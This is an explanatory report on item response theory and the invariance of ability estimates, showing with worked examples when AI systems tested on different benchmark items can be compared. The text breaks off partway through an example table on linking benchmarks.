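# Invariance of ability estimates across item sets, and when evaluated systems can be compared

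## Ability, difficulty and the invariance claim

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that explain answers to test questions by the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. Psychometricians, the statisticians of testing, developed it from the 1950s onwards for educational tests. Researchers now also apply it to AI benchmarks, which are collections of scored tasks for AI systems. Much of its appeal rests on invariance, the property that a test-taker's estimated ability should be the same whichever questions are on the test. Likewise, a question's estimated difficulty should be the same whoever answers it. Dorans (1985), in *Item Parameter Invariance*, called this half of the claim "the cornerstone" of the theory. If both halves hold, evaluators can compare AI systems that have answered no questions in common.

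"Model" is ambiguous in this field, so this report uses "system" for whatever someone evaluates, usually an AI model, and "person" for a human test-taker. An item is one scored question or task. The measurement model is the statistical model that links ability to answers.

The percentage of items a system answers correctly depends on the items as well as the system. If one system scores 81% on one set of items and another scores 62% on a different set, the first system may be better, or its items may have been easier. We can't tell which from the percentages alone. Percentages rank systems fairly only when every system answers the same items. In AI evaluation, systems often don't, because newer benchmarks replace older ones and developers choose which results to publish.

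### Three logistic models

The simplest measurement model gives each item one number, its difficulty b, and each system one number, its ability θ (theta). The chance P that the system gets the item right is

P = exp(θ − b) / (1 + exp(θ − b))

where exp(x) is the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Only the difference θ − b matters. When ability equals difficulty, P is one half. A system one unit above an item succeeds 73% of the time, two units above 88%, one unit below 27%. This is the one-parameter logistic model, or Rasch model, after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. Abilities can in principle take any value, but in practice, according to Partchev (2004), in *A visual guide to item response theory*, they usually fall somewhere between −3 and 3.

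Items differ in more than difficulty. Some separate strong from weak systems sharply, while others let weak systems through and trip up strong ones. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a, a positive number that multiplies the difference:

P = exp(a(θ − b)) / (1 + exp(a(θ − b)))

With a = 2, a system one unit above the item's difficulty succeeds 88% of the time instead of 73%, and a system one unit below it succeeds 12% of the time instead of 27%. The larger a is, the more steeply the probability of success rises with ability around the item's difficulty.

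Multiple-choice items raise a further complication, since even a hopeless system sometimes guesses right. The three-parameter model puts a floor c under the curve:

P = c + (1 − c) · exp(a(θ − b)) / (1 + exp(a(θ − b)))

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a chapter of a textbook on measuring AI systems, suggests a c of about 0.25 for an item with four options. A system whose ability equals the item's difficulty then succeeds 62.5% of the time, because the floor raises the probability of success at every ability level. Setting c to 0 gives the two-parameter model, and also setting a to 1 gives the one-parameter model.

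Testing organisations choose among the three models partly out of habit. Rupp and Zumbo (2003) observed in *Which Model is Best?* that the Educational Testing Service and CTB/McGraw-Hill, two large American test companies, were known for using the three-parameter model, while the National Board of Medical Examiners often used the one-parameter model.

### A worked example

In the one-parameter model, a system with ability θ = 1 has chances of 88%, 82% and 73% of correctly answering three easy items with difficulties −1, −0.5 and 0, an average of 81%. On three hard items with difficulties 1, 1.5 and 2, its chances are 50%, 38% and 27%, an average of 38%. A stronger system, with θ = 2, does better on both sets.

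| System | Expected score, easy set | Expected score, hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker, θ = 1 | 81% | 38% |
| Stronger, θ = 2 | 92% | 62% |

The raw scores in either column rank the two systems correctly. But suppose the weaker system takes the easy set and the stronger one takes the hard set. Their expected raw scores are then 81% and 62%, so the weaker system appears to be ahead by 19 points. Their abilities are still 1 and 2. An evaluator who knew the item difficulties and could estimate θ from the answers would therefore rank the systems correctly, even though the raw scores are misleading.

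### Working back from answers to ability

The difficulties come from a calibration study, in which many systems answer the items and the analyst estimates each item's difficulty (and discrimination, if the measurement model has one) from their answers. According to Partchev, evaluators can give different items to different test-takers and still get comparable ability estimates if the measurement model is "(more or less) true" and the analyst knows the item parameters.

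Two assumptions connect a system's whole record of answers to a single ability, θ. Unidimensionality means that nothing about a system other than θ systematically affects which items it gets right. Local independence means that among systems with the same θ, success on one item is unrelated to success on another. Answers will still correlate across all systems, often strongly, because able systems do well on nearly all items.

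Benchmark items can violate local independence when they share a reading passage or a few-shot prompt template (the worked examples that precede a question), both of which the Stanford chapter mentions. Ten questions on one passage then count as ten pieces of evidence, though they may provide only as much as two or three independent questions would. A second trait produces a similar dependence. If coding skill affects results in addition to θ, systems with equal θ will tend to pass or fail the coding items together.

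When local independence holds, the probability of a whole record is the product of the probabilities of its responses. Suppose a system takes the easy set, gets the items at −1 and −0.5 right, and misses the one at 0. The probability of that record is P₁ × P₂ × (1 − P₃), which depends on θ. It is 0.228 at θ = 0, 0.231 at θ = 0.22, and 0.194 at θ = 1. Statisticians call this function of θ the likelihood. The maximum likelihood estimate is the θ at which it peaks, here 0.22. A computer finds the peak by making repeated small corrections to an estimate. The online chapter *Model estimation* describes a procedure that stops once the correction falls below a threshold such as 0.001.

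In the one-parameter model, the likelihood peaks at the ability where the expected number of right answers equals the actual number. If each set in the example had 300 items, 100 at each difficulty, the weaker system might get 243 right on the easy set and the stronger 185 right on the hard set. These counts are close to what the model predicts, and they give ability estimates of 1.00 and 1.99. The estimates put the systems in the correct order, which the raw scores did not, and the gap between them is nearly correct.

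It follows that under the one-parameter model, two systems with equal scores on the same items always get the same ability estimate. Under the two-parameter model they may not, because each right answer is weighted by the item's discrimination. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports two language models that both answered 83.3% of the items correctly. The one that did better on the harder items received an ability of 1.2, and the other received a lower one. The estimates differed because the harder items were also more discriminating; the two-parameter model gives no extra credit for difficulty itself. Had all the items been equally discriminating, a system that solved only the harder half would have got the same estimate as one that solved only the easier half.

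### What exactly is invariant

The invariance claim is that, if one measurement model is true of every item in two sets and every system in question, each system has a single θ, which gives its chance of success on items from either set. Each item likewise has a single a, b and c, whichever group of systems answers it. Both statements hold once the zero and unit of the scale are fixed.

The invariance claim is about parameters, the true values in the measurement model. Rupp and Zumbo carry out their whole analysis at the population level, so chance differences between samples play no part. They also distinguish a lack of invariance from misfit. Invariance fails if an item's difficulty changes between two calibrations while the same measurement model holds in both. If the item instead follows the one-parameter model in one calibration and needs a different discrimination in the next, the one-parameter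 model no longer holds, and there is no shared set of parameters to compare.

Put this way, the property is close to a tautology. If one θ governs a system's answers to all the items, the same θ governs its answers to any subset of them. The empirical question is whether one θ does govern all the answers, and fitting a logistic curve to a benchmark doesn't make that true. This is presumably why Rupp, in *Investigations of parameter invariance in IRT models*, objected to researchers who treat invariance as something the models guarantee, and called the belief a myth.

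In the one-parameter model, the logarithm of the odds of success, ln(P / (1 − P)), equals θ − b. Subtracting one system's log-odds from another's on the same item therefore cancels the difficulty b and leaves the difference between their abilities, however hard the item is. Rasch treated this separation of ability from difficulty as a requirement that a test has to meet. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) relies on the same cancellation to compare how well language models answer one question in several languages. Difficulty cancels there because the paper assumes that translation leaves it unchanged. If a translation made a question harder, the loss would show up as lower ability in that language, and the error could not be detected from the calculation.

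The proviso about zero and unit matters more than it may seem. Add 5 to every ability and every difficulty in the worked example. The systems now stand at 6 and 7, the easy items at 4, 4.5 and 5, and every predicted percentage is what it was before, because θ − b hasn't changed. No quantity of data could show that one set of numbers is right and the other wrong. In the two- and three-parameter models the unit is free as well. van der Linden and Barrett (2015), in *Linking Item Response Model Parameters*, set out the general rule: for any positive u and any v, replace

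θ by uθ + v, b by ub + v, and a by a/u

and the product a(θ − b) stays exactly the same. In the one-parameter model the convention a = 1 has already settled the unit, so only the zero remains open.

Statisticians call such parameters not identifiable because different values imply the same distribution of answers. Van der Linden and Barrett show cases in which even the guessing floor c, which many assume is exempt, lacks a unique value. The usual remedy is a convention, such as setting the mean ability of the systems in the calibration study to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. But each new calibration applies that convention to its own group.

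Suppose one laboratory calibrates the easy set on systems whose abilities average 0 on the scale of the worked example, and another calibrates the hard set on much stronger systems that average 2, with the same spread. Each laboratory sets zero at the average of its own systems. The weaker system gets a 1 from the first laboratory and the stronger gets a 0 from the second. The order is wrong again, although the measurement model is true, the items are well behaved and neither laboratory made an error. Van der Linden and Barrett ask why anything further is necessary when the item parameters already adjust for differences between items. They answer that two calibrations differ in the restrictions that fixed their scales. Comparing the systems requires working out u and v from items or systems that both calibrations share, which psychometricians call linking.

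### Why estimates still move with the items

Evaluators cannot observe θ. They see only an estimate of it, which depends on which items the system took. van der Linden (1993), in *Sample Independency in the Rasch Model?*, warned against the phrase "sample-independent estimation" for this reason. He pointed out that in any estimation problem, one can estimate the same parameter from any sample. How well one can estimate it depends on the items.

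In the one-parameter model, each item's information is P(1 − P), where P is the system's probability of answering correctly. Information is highest, at 0.25, when the item's difficulty equals the system's ability, and it shrinks as the item gets easier or harder than that. A test's information is the sum over its items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of that sum.

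For the weaker system in the example, the easy set provides information of 0.45, giving a standard error of 1.49, and the hard set provides 0.68, giving a standard error of 1.21. The hard set therefore measures this system more precisely, even though the system scores only 38% on it and 81% on the easy set. Both errors are larger than the one-unit gap between the two systems, so three items per set cannot establish which system is stronger. With 300 items per set, the errors fall to 0.15 and 0.12, which is small enough to detect the gap. Since no item in this model can contribute more than 0.25 to the information, a standard error of 0.2 requires at least 100 items, even if every item's difficulty exactly matches the system's ability.

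AI evaluators have begun to choose items this way. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) shortens AI safety benchmarks by first removing items on which a group of training models hardly differ, then selecting, one at a time, the remaining item that most reduces those models' summed standard errors.

Maximum likelihood estimates can be infinite, which is a worse problem than imprecision. If a system answers every item correctly, the likelihood keeps rising as θ grows, so the estimate is infinite. If it answers every item wrong, the estimate is minus infinity. This can happen often on easy tests. The weaker system, whose true ability is 1, gets all three easy items right 53% of the time. In a real data set with 1,000 examinees and a short, easy test, *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) found 323 whose maximum likelihood estimate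 was at the edge of the scale. (In the paper's own model, ability runs from 0 to 1, so extreme records end up at a boundary instead of at infinity.) The expected share, based on the paper's simulations of less easy five-item tests, was 14.5%. The paper recommends flagging such estimates and never reporting them as ability levels.

Bayesian estimates avoid the infinities. The analyst starts with a prior, which is a distribution of plausible abilities before any answers are seen, and multiplies it by the likelihood. The prior is often a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The estimate is the peak or the mean of the resulting curve. Here are the maximum likelihood and Bayesian (peak) estimates for every possible score on the two three-item sets.

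| Items right | Maximum likelihood, easy set | Maximum likelihood, hard set | Bayesian, easy set | Bayesian, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | −∞ | −1.09 | −0.41 |
| 1 | −1.22 | 0.78 | −0.50 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 2.22 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 3 | +∞ | +∞ | 0.71 | 1.50 |

The Bayesian estimates are finite, but the prior pulls them towards 0. The stronger system, whose true ability is 2, can't get an estimate above 0.71 on the easy set however well it does. Over repeated attempts, its estimate would average 0.56 on the easy set and 0.81 on the hard set. Both averages are far below its true ability, and they differ although the system hasn't changed. This illustrates van der Linden's argument that on tests of finite length even the mean of an ability estimate is likely to depend on the items. Galdin and Laurencelle, in *Assessing parameter invariance in item response theory’s logistic two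 item parameter model*, also found, in simulations with the two-parameter model, that Bayesian ability estimates have an intrinsic bias and improve as the number of items grows.

The pull toward the average is stronger when the items provide less information, so a strong system with a short test record gets an estimate closer to the average than an equally strong system with a long record. Ranking systems by their Bayesian estimates therefore partly ranks them by how much testing they had.

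Adding items removes most of this discrepancy. With 300 items per set and scores in line with expectation, the stronger system's Bayesian estimates are 1.92 on the easy set and 1.97 on the hard one. Weighted likelihood estimation, which needs no prior, also removes the largest part of the bias in maximum likelihood estimates. It is one of several methods that *Regularized Bayesian calibration and scoring of the WD-FAB IRT model* (2020) considers for a work-disability questionnaire. *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026), drawing on a 1993 result by Chang and Stout, notes that maximum likelihood, weighted likelihood and Bayesian estimates all converge as tests lengthen, provided the test is reasonably well designed and the prior doesn't rule out the true ability. Van der Linden prefers to call the invariance that remains consistency, meaning that as the number of items goes to infinity, the expected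 estimate becomes the same whatever the test contains.

Estimation error also complicates any check on whether invariance holds. A common check is to calibrate the same items on two groups and correlate the difficulties. *ROAR-CAT*, a report on an online reading test, did this for a calibration sample and three school samples and found correlations of 0.82 to 0.93 across all items. Even perfect invariance would have produced values below 1, because each difficulty is estimated from a limited sample. A higher correlation would not establish invariance either, because Rupp found that correlations can miss differences between groups. For example, if 10 of 100 items are harder by 0.8 for one group, and the test's difficulties have a standard deviation of 1, the two sets of true difficulties will still correlate at about 0.97.

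### When difficulties drift

Rupp and Zumbo calculated how much harm a modest failure of invariance does in the case of drift, where an item's difficulty changes over time but the evaluator keeps using the old value. They define the bias on an item as the success probability at the original difficulty minus the probability at the new one. For items with the same discrimination and difficulty, the bias under the three-parameter model is (1 − c) times the bias under the two-parameter model, where c is the guessing floor, because the floor flattens the curve. In one of their examples, an item has a discrimination of 1.5 and its difficulty rises from 0 to 0.6. The success probability falls by at most about 22 percentage points without guessing, and by at most about 15 with a guessing floor of 0.3.

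No measurement model was the most robust overall. With a drift of 0.8, an item with discrimination 2 is more biased than one with discrimination 1 for systems whose ability is near the item's difficulty, and less biased for systems whose ability is far from it.

A bias of 0.1 per item was typical of many of the cases they examined. At that rate, ten drifting items shift the expected score by one point, which they consider minute for most purposes. But the importance of the shift depends on the length of the test and how many of its items drifted. In the one-parameter model, the error in ability is roughly the average drift across the items, weighted towards the more informative ones. If a tenth of the items become harder by 0.8, ability estimates come out about 0.08 too low, which hardly matters next to a standard error of 0.15. If all the items become harder by 0.8, every ability estimate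 comes out 0.8 too low. The pattern of right and wrong answers then fits the measurement model as well as before, so the error can't be detected from that test alone.

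## Invariance as a requirement that items must meet

When a system's answers do not all depend on one ability, an analyst can change either the measurement model or the items so that the two fit. Followers of Georg Rasch change the items. They hold that a test must meet the condition of invariance before its results count as measurements, and they reject items that violate it.

### Thurstone's yardstick

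The American psychologist Louis Thurstone made this demand before Rasch, in his 1928 paper *Attitudes Can Be Measured*, which explains how to build scales of opinion on pacifism, prohibition and the church. He argued that a yardstick would be less trustworthy if its readings depended on whether the object being measured was a rug, a picture or a piece of paper. Likewise, the positions of the statements on an opinion scale should not depend on the opinions of the people who helped to build the scale.

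In Thurstone's method, two or three hundred readers sort statements on a topic such as war into eleven piles, from one extreme to the other. A statement's position is the median of the readers' placements. Thurstone required that this position not depend on the readers' own opinions. To test this, he proposed building the scale twice from the same statements, once with several hundred militarists and once with several hundred pacifists, and comparing the positions. He did not yet have such data and admitted that he was assuming the positions would agree.

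Thurstone also had a rule for discarding statements that people endorse for reasons other than their attitude. A pacifist, for example, might agree that war encourages invention simply because he thinks it is true. People who endorse a statement should seldom endorse others far from it on the scale. If many do, something other than their view of war is affecting their answers. He warned that the rule works only if most of the statements clearly relate to the attitude being scaled.

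### Specific objectivity

Rasch arrived at the same requirement while working on a practical problem. In 1951 the Danish Ministry of Social Affairs wanted to know how reading had developed in 125 former pupils with serious reading difficulties. The pupils had taken reading tests throughout their school years, but their teachers had given them harder texts as they improved, so their error counts were not comparable. In *On Specific Objectivity* (1977), Rasch recalled describing his solution in 1959 to the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch, who was astonished that the term for the person had dropped out of the equations. Rasch saw why that mattered only some days later, and he began looking for every model with the same property.

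Rasch (1961), in *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology*, made invariance a set of requirements. A comparison of two persons should not depend on which items they took or who else took part, and a comparison of two items should not depend on who answered them or which other items were in the study. He later called this specific objectivity.

Rasch's example of a comparison that fails uses two ashtrays and six drops of increasing height. The heavy ashtray survives the four lowest drops and the light one only the two lowest. Someone who tries the two lowest and the two highest drops will find the ashtrays equally solid, but someone who tries the middle two will find the heavy one more solid. The word "specific" limits the claim to a stated collection of objects and tests, which Rasch called the frame of reference.

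### Two systems and one item

Masters (2001), in *The Key to Objective Measurement*, gives a short derivation. Systems A and B, with abilities θ_A and θ_B, independently attempt one item of difficulty b. Their chances of success are P_A and P_B. If both succeed or both fail, the item gives no reason to rank one above the other. That leaves two outcomes:

chance that only A succeeds = P_A(1 − P_B)

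chance that only B succeeds = P_B(1 − P_A)

Under the one-parameter model, P / (1 − P) equals exp(θ − b). Dividing the first chance by the second therefore gives

exp(θ_A − b) / exp(θ_B − b) = exp(θ_A − θ_B)

and the difficulty has cancelled. For two systems with abilities 2 and 1, the odds are 2.7 to 1 that the stronger is the one that succeeds, given that exactly one does. Those odds are the same on a very easy item and on a very hard one.

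In practice, an analyst can estimate the gap by counting items, without using their difficulties. Masters divides the number of items that only A got right by the number that only B got right, and takes the logarithm. With 300 items in each set from the earlier worked example, the model predicts that on the easy set, about 52 items are solved only by the stronger system and 19 only by the weaker one. On the hard set, it predicts 112 and 41. Both ratios have a logarithm of about 1.0, which is the true gap.

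This count requires both systems to have tried the same items. To compare systems that took different items, the analyst first calibrates the items by applying the same argument to pairs of items instead of pairs of systems. If one system attempts two items and solves exactly one, the odds that it solved the first depend only on the difference in difficulty between them. The analyst can therefore use any group of systems for the calibration.

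### Why the total score is enough

A statistic is sufficient for a parameter if, once an analyst knows the statistic, the rest of the data adds no information about the parameter. In the one-parameter model, the number of right answers is sufficient for ability. If local independence holds, the probability of a record with S right answers is

exp(θS − the summed difficulties of the items answered correctly) / D

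where D is the product of 1 + exp(θ − b) over all the items. Two records with the same total have the same θS and the same D, so their relative probability does not involve θ.

If a system solves two of the three easy items, whose difficulties are −1, −0.5 and 0, the probability that it missed the hardest is 50.6%, the middle one 30.7% and the easiest 18.6%. These probabilities are the same for weak and strong systems. Therefore, only the number of items solved is evidence about the system's ability, while which items it solved is evidence about their difficulties.

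Rasch also deduced from his model that all tables of right and wrong answers with the same total for each test-taker and each item are equally probable. An analyst can therefore check whether data fit the model without first estimating abilities or difficulties.

These results fail when items differ in discrimination. In the two-parameter model, the log-odds in Masters's derivation become a(θ_A − θ_B). For a gap of one unit, the odds in favour of the stronger system are 1.6 to 1 on an item with discrimination 0.5 and 7.4 to 1 on an item with discrimination 2. The count therefore depends on the mix of items, and the total score is no longer a sufficient statistic for ability.

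Which of two items is harder can depend on the system taking the test. Suppose both items have difficulty 0, but the first has a discrimination of 0.5 and the second has a discrimination of 2. A system with ability −1 solves the first item 38% of the time and the second 12% of the time. A system with ability 1 solves them 62% and 88% of the time. The second item is therefore harder than the first for the weaker system but easier for the stronger one.

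### Wright's law students

The psychometrician Benjamin Wright set out to show that real data could meet the requirement. In *Sample-free Test Calibration and Person Measurement* (1967), he used the answers of 976 beginning law students to 48 reading comprehension items from the Law School Admission Test.

He first calibrated the test separately on two groups, the 325 students with the lowest scores and the 303 with the highest. The best student in the low group answered 23 items correctly, and the worst in the high group answered 33. The two calibrations still gave almost the same table for converting scores into abilities, with a slight systematic difference.

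He then split the test into its 24 easiest and 24 hardest items and estimated each student's ability twice.

| | Easy half | Hard half | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean items right | 17.16 | 10.38 | 6.78 |
| Mean estimated ability | 0.464 | 0.403 | 0.061 |

Wright also divided the difference between each student's two ability estimates by the measurement error expected for that difference. If the estimates from the two halves differed only because of measurement error, the results should have had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They had a mean of 0.003 and a standard deviation of 1.014.

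The mean is weaker evidence than the standard deviation. Wright calibrated the items on the same 976 students, and calibration sets the difficulties to reproduce how many students solved each item, so the halves were bound to agree closely on average. If some students had been unusually good at hard items for a reason other than general reading ability, their two estimates would have differed by more than measurement error, which would have increased the standard deviation. But an ability estimate from 24 items is imprecise, and the differences between the two estimates had a standard deviation of 0.75, so modest violations of invariance could have gone unnoticed.

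Wright pointed out that the items had not been written to suit the model. They were multiple-choice, so students could guess, they shared reading passages, and they varied considerably in discrimination. He took the result as a sign that the model works despite these faults. It may also mean that his check was not very sensitive to them.

### Keeping the model and changing the items

Wright advised test makers to respond to poor model fit by looking for better items, whereas statisticians usually look for a better model. He recommended writing wrong options that make guessing rare, trying the items out, and keeping those that discriminate about equally. He accepted that guessing and discrimination play some part in any real test, but asked how large a part anyone would want them to play. He wrote that discrimination is "fatal to objectivity" as a permanent part of the measurement model.

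On this view, a misfitting item is a defect in the instrument. Adding a parameter to accommodate it would improve the fit but leave the defect in place, so the test maker should rewrite or remove the item.

In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) applied the same reasoning to AI. Developers usually report a system's average score on a benchmark and treat it as a summary of what the system can do. If that average is a sufficient statistic for ability, and local independence holds, the Rasch model must be true of the benchmark. Success on any item should then be positively correlated with success on every other item, or at worst uncorrelated, so an item that strong systems tend to fail and weak ones tend to pass is suspect.

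The study used three signals of such trouble:

- the item's average tetrachoric correlation with the other items, which estimates how strongly two continuous traits are related when the data show only passes and failures;
- its scalability coefficient, which compares the item's association with the others to what chance would produce;
- its correlation with the total score.

Truong and colleagues applied them to nine benchmarks, each answered by 40 to 91 language models. For every benchmark, experts examined the 50 questions with the most suspicious tetrachoric correlations. The experts included two licensed medical professionals for the medical questions and a native speaker for a set of Thai exams. On the benchmark where the method did best, 42 of the 50 questions (84%) had real flaws.

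Some flaws were in the questions and others were in the marking. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the automatic grader rejected "$7.00" because the answer key had "7". In one Thai question, the software that read the scanned exam had apparently mistaken the numeral seven for a three, leaving no correct option. Using the method, the GSM8K reviewer also found 16 faulty questions that an earlier revision had missed. Such faults can badly distort comparisons. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, ranked third from last on GSM8K before revision and second after it.

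For comparison with the 84%, human reviewers checked the first 100 GSM8K questions without statistical screening and judged about 30% invalid, nearly all because of grading. Random checking would therefore also have found many faults on that benchmark. The screening needs a varied group of systems, because models with similar training tend to make the same mistakes. The paper recommends 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

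More importantly, passing this screen does not establish specific objectivity. The proofs that the correlations can't be negative assume only that the items measure a single ability and that success on each item becomes more likely as that ability rises. The two-parameter model also meets those conditions, so a benchmark with widely varying discriminations could pass without a single flag even though the item-free comparison would fail on it. The screen is good at finding broken questions, but Wright's goal was more ambitious.

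### What is lost when items go

Removing misfitting items may narrow what a test measures. For example, a benchmark might have 90 arithmetic problems and 10 geometry problems, and systems good at arithmetic might be no better than others at geometry. The geometry problems would then correlate weakly with the total score. An analyst who deleted them would be left with a well-fitting test of arithmetic, even though nothing was wrong with the geometry problems. Truong and colleagues list this danger among the known criticisms of their signals, and they sent flagged questions to experts instead of deleting them automatically.

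Thurstone's warning applies here too. Screening finds the minority of items that behave differently from the rest, but it can't determine whether the minority or the majority is flawed. If most of a benchmark's questions had leaked into training data, screening might flag the uncontaminated ones.

The Rasch school can reply that specific objectivity was only meant to hold within its frame of reference. If geometry and arithmetic don't fit on one scale, a single number for both was already misleading, and the geometry problems should have a separate scale. This seems right, but an evaluator who wanted to compare systems on mathematics now has a comparison on arithmetic and has to report it as one.

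Stanford AIMS Lab warns that an analyst who deletes enough items can almost always make the rest fit, even if the data are noise. A good fit after deleting items is convincing only if the analyst had principled reasons for each deletion and the fit is better than chance.

### Sample-free does not mean equally precise

The school's own slogans, "sample-free" and "test-free", are overstated if taken literally. The counting method, like maximum likelihood, has a precision that depends on the items. Its standard error is about 0.27 on the easy set and 0.18 on the hard one, where the two systems differ on more items.

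The choice of persons also affects estimates of item difficulty, even when the equations used to estimate it contain no abilities. Tutz (2024), in *Invariance of comparisons*, used such a method to estimate the difficulties of six items from simulated groups of 100 persons. The average error was 0.23 when the abilities were spread around the middle of the scale and 0.31 when most of them were high.

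The school's careful statements allow for this objection. *Dichotomous Rasch Model derived from Specific Objectivity* defines test-free measurement as ability estimates that are "as independent as is statistically possible" of the items. Wright promised only that estimates from different items would be statistically equivalent. So the objection counts against the slogans more than the theory. In *Sample Independency in the Rasch Model?*, van der Linden objected to "sample-independent estimation", but he granted the Rasch model a consistency that he thought no other model with a separate parameter for each test-taker could offer.

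### Separation without the Rasch model

The school has also claimed that only its own models will do. Wright called this a mathematical fact in 1967, and Douglas and Wright (1986), in *The Two Category Model for Objective Measurement*, set out to complete the proof. Tutz disputes it. He considers every model of the form

P = F(θ − b)

where F is any strictly increasing curve from 0 to 1, the same for all items. Applying the inverse of F to P recovers θ − b. Subtracting the results for two systems on the same item then removes b, exactly as in the Rasch model. The logistic curve is one choice of F. The bell-shaped normal distribution supplies another, and in practice the two fit data almost equally well, which made Tutz doubt that one could allow objective comparison and the other forbid it.

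The logistic curve is still special in a narrower sense, because it is the only one that makes the total score sufficient. The counting method fails with the normal curve because the odds it relies on change with item difficulty. If two systems have abilities 2 and 1 and only one of them succeeds on an item, the odds that it is the stronger one are 5.3 to 1 at difficulty 1 and 8.1 to 1 at difficulty 3. Ability and difficulty are still separable in the success probabilities, but a single right or wrong answer doesn't reveal them.

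Tutz's estimator replaces each 0 and 1 with a value slightly inside the range, so that the inverse of F stays finite. In his simulations it recovered difficulties rather well under several curves, including lopsided ones. When the Rasch model was true, it was somewhat less accurate than the standard Rasch method, with an average error of 0.27 against 0.23. People evaluating AI systems may be able to estimate P more directly, because an AI system, unlike a person, can usefully answer the same question fifty times, and its success rate is then an estimate of P.

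Tutz's result weakens the case for requiring the logistic curve, but it barely helps with items whose discriminations differ, since all the items must still share one curve. For such items, Tutz mentions a 1995 proposal by Irtel that compares three persons at once. In the two-parameter model, the log-odds gap between the first and second person on an item, divided by the gap between the second and third, is the same whatever the item's discrimination.

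## Invariance as a result of a well-fitting model

Unlike Wright, Frederic Lord, a psychometrician at the Educational Testing Service, kept items with unequal discriminations and added discrimination to the measurement model. For multiple-choice tests, he also added the guessing floor. *Statistical Theories of Mental Test Scores*, the 1968 textbook Lord wrote with Melvin Novick, introduced many test makers to this kind of model through chapters by the statistician Allan Birnbaum. Ronald Hambleton, of the University of Massachusetts, later became one of the approach's best-known teachers.

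Lord and Hambleton hold that invariance follows from the measurement model whenever that model is true of the data. The analyst therefore picks the model that best describes the answers, checks how well it fits, and relies on invariance only as far as the fit allows. According to *Fundamentals of Item Response Theory*, a 1991 textbook by Hambleton, Hariharan Swaminathan and Jane Rogers, invariance either holds or does not hold in the population, but analysts working from a sample can confirm it only to a degree.

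### What a richer model can repair

Suppose a weak system, with ability −1, takes two sets of four-option items, one with difficulty −1 and the other with difficulty 1. Because of guessing, the probability of a correct answer is at least 0.25 on every item. The analyst knows the difficulties and must choose a measurement model.

| Item difficulty | Expected score | Ability, one-parameter model | Ability, three-parameter model |
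|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 62.5% | −0.49 | −1 |
| 1 | 33.9% | 0.33 | −1 |

The one-parameter model does not account for guessing, and lucky guesses make up a larger share of the score on the hard set. Its ability estimate for the same system is therefore 0.8 units higher on the hard items than on the easy ones. The three-parameter model estimates the ability correctly from both sets. Wright would have rewritten the items to make guessing rare, but people who evaluate AI systems usually use benchmarks that others wrote, so changing the model may be their only option.

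Lord's approach also keeps items that Wright would have thrown out. If most items on a test have a discrimination of 1, the Rasch school regards an item with discrimination 2 as a misfit. Lord would have regarded it as the most useful item on the test, because an item's information in the two-parameter model is a²P(1 − P). An item with discrimination 2 therefore provides up to 1.0, four times the maximum for an item with discrimination 1.

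A more flexible model has more parameters to estimate. The floor is especially hard to estimate, because only answers from systems far too weak for an item provide information about it. Large testing companies can collect answers from thousands of students per item, whereas Truong and colleagues had fewer than a hundred language models per benchmark.

### Checking the fit

Hambleton and his co-authors recommended three kinds of evidence for judging whether a model fits. The analyst checks the model's assumptions, such as unidimensionality; tests invariance directly, by calibrating the items on different groups or scoring the same people on different items; and compares the model's predictions with the actual answers. The direct test addresses Rupp's complaint about people who take invariance for granted, because it requires them to check whether invariance holds.

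An analyst can check the model's predictions by sorting test-takers into groups of similar estimated ability and comparing each group's success rate on an item with the predicted rate. Suppose the model predicts 60% and the actual rate is 75%. In a group of 2,000 people, the standard error is about 1 percentage point, so the item clearly doesn't fit. In a group of 20 AI systems, it is about 11 points, and the discrepancy could easily be chance.

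With thousands of people, almost any model will fail a statistical test on some item, and the analyst has to judge whether the failure is large enough to matter. But a bad model may pass when the sample is only a few dozen systems, so passing is weaker evidence of good fit for most AI benchmarks than for a national school exam.

### Item banks and adaptive tests

When a model fits well, test makers can keep an item bank, a store of items calibrated on one scale. To add a new item, they include it in a test of old items. They estimate each person's ability from the old items, then estimate the new item's difficulty and discrimination from how people at each ability level do on it. They can also retire old items without losing the scale. Rasch models support item banks too, but Lord's models allow the items in a bank to differ in discrimination.

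An adaptive test selects items from a bank as it runs. It starts with an item of medium difficulty, estimates ability from the answer, and picks the item that gives the most information at that estimate. It repeats this until the standard error is small enough. Under the one-parameter model, 40 items of difficulty 3 measure a system of ability 3 with a standard error of 0.32. The same precision would take about 221 items of difficulty 0.

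Two people who take an adaptive test may get entirely different items. An unusually good candidate will probably get a much harder test than a poor one, so their percentages correct may be nearly the same. The test maker therefore compares their estimated abilities, and the comparison is only as good as the measurement model and its calibration.

### A scale for AI benchmarks

The fullest attempt to do this for AI treats whole benchmarks as if they were items. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out to compare systems from different years, which is hard to do with any one benchmark because new systems soon score close to 100% on it. The paper came from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and Google DeepMind, which also funded it. Its formula is

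score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). C is the system's capability, Epoch's word for ability. D is the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. This is the two-parameter model with a benchmark in place of an item and a percentage in place of a right or wrong answer.

The data cover 179 systems and 38 benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores, about a fifth, or roughly seven benchmarks per system. Epoch AI ran some of the evaluations itself with a consistent setup and took the others from outside sources, whose setups vary. When a system had several results on one benchmark from different settings, Ho and colleagues kept the highest.

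Systems with no benchmark in common are connected through others. In this invented example, both benchmarks have a slope of 1.

| System | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | not tested |
| Middle | 88% | 27% |
| New | not tested | 50% |

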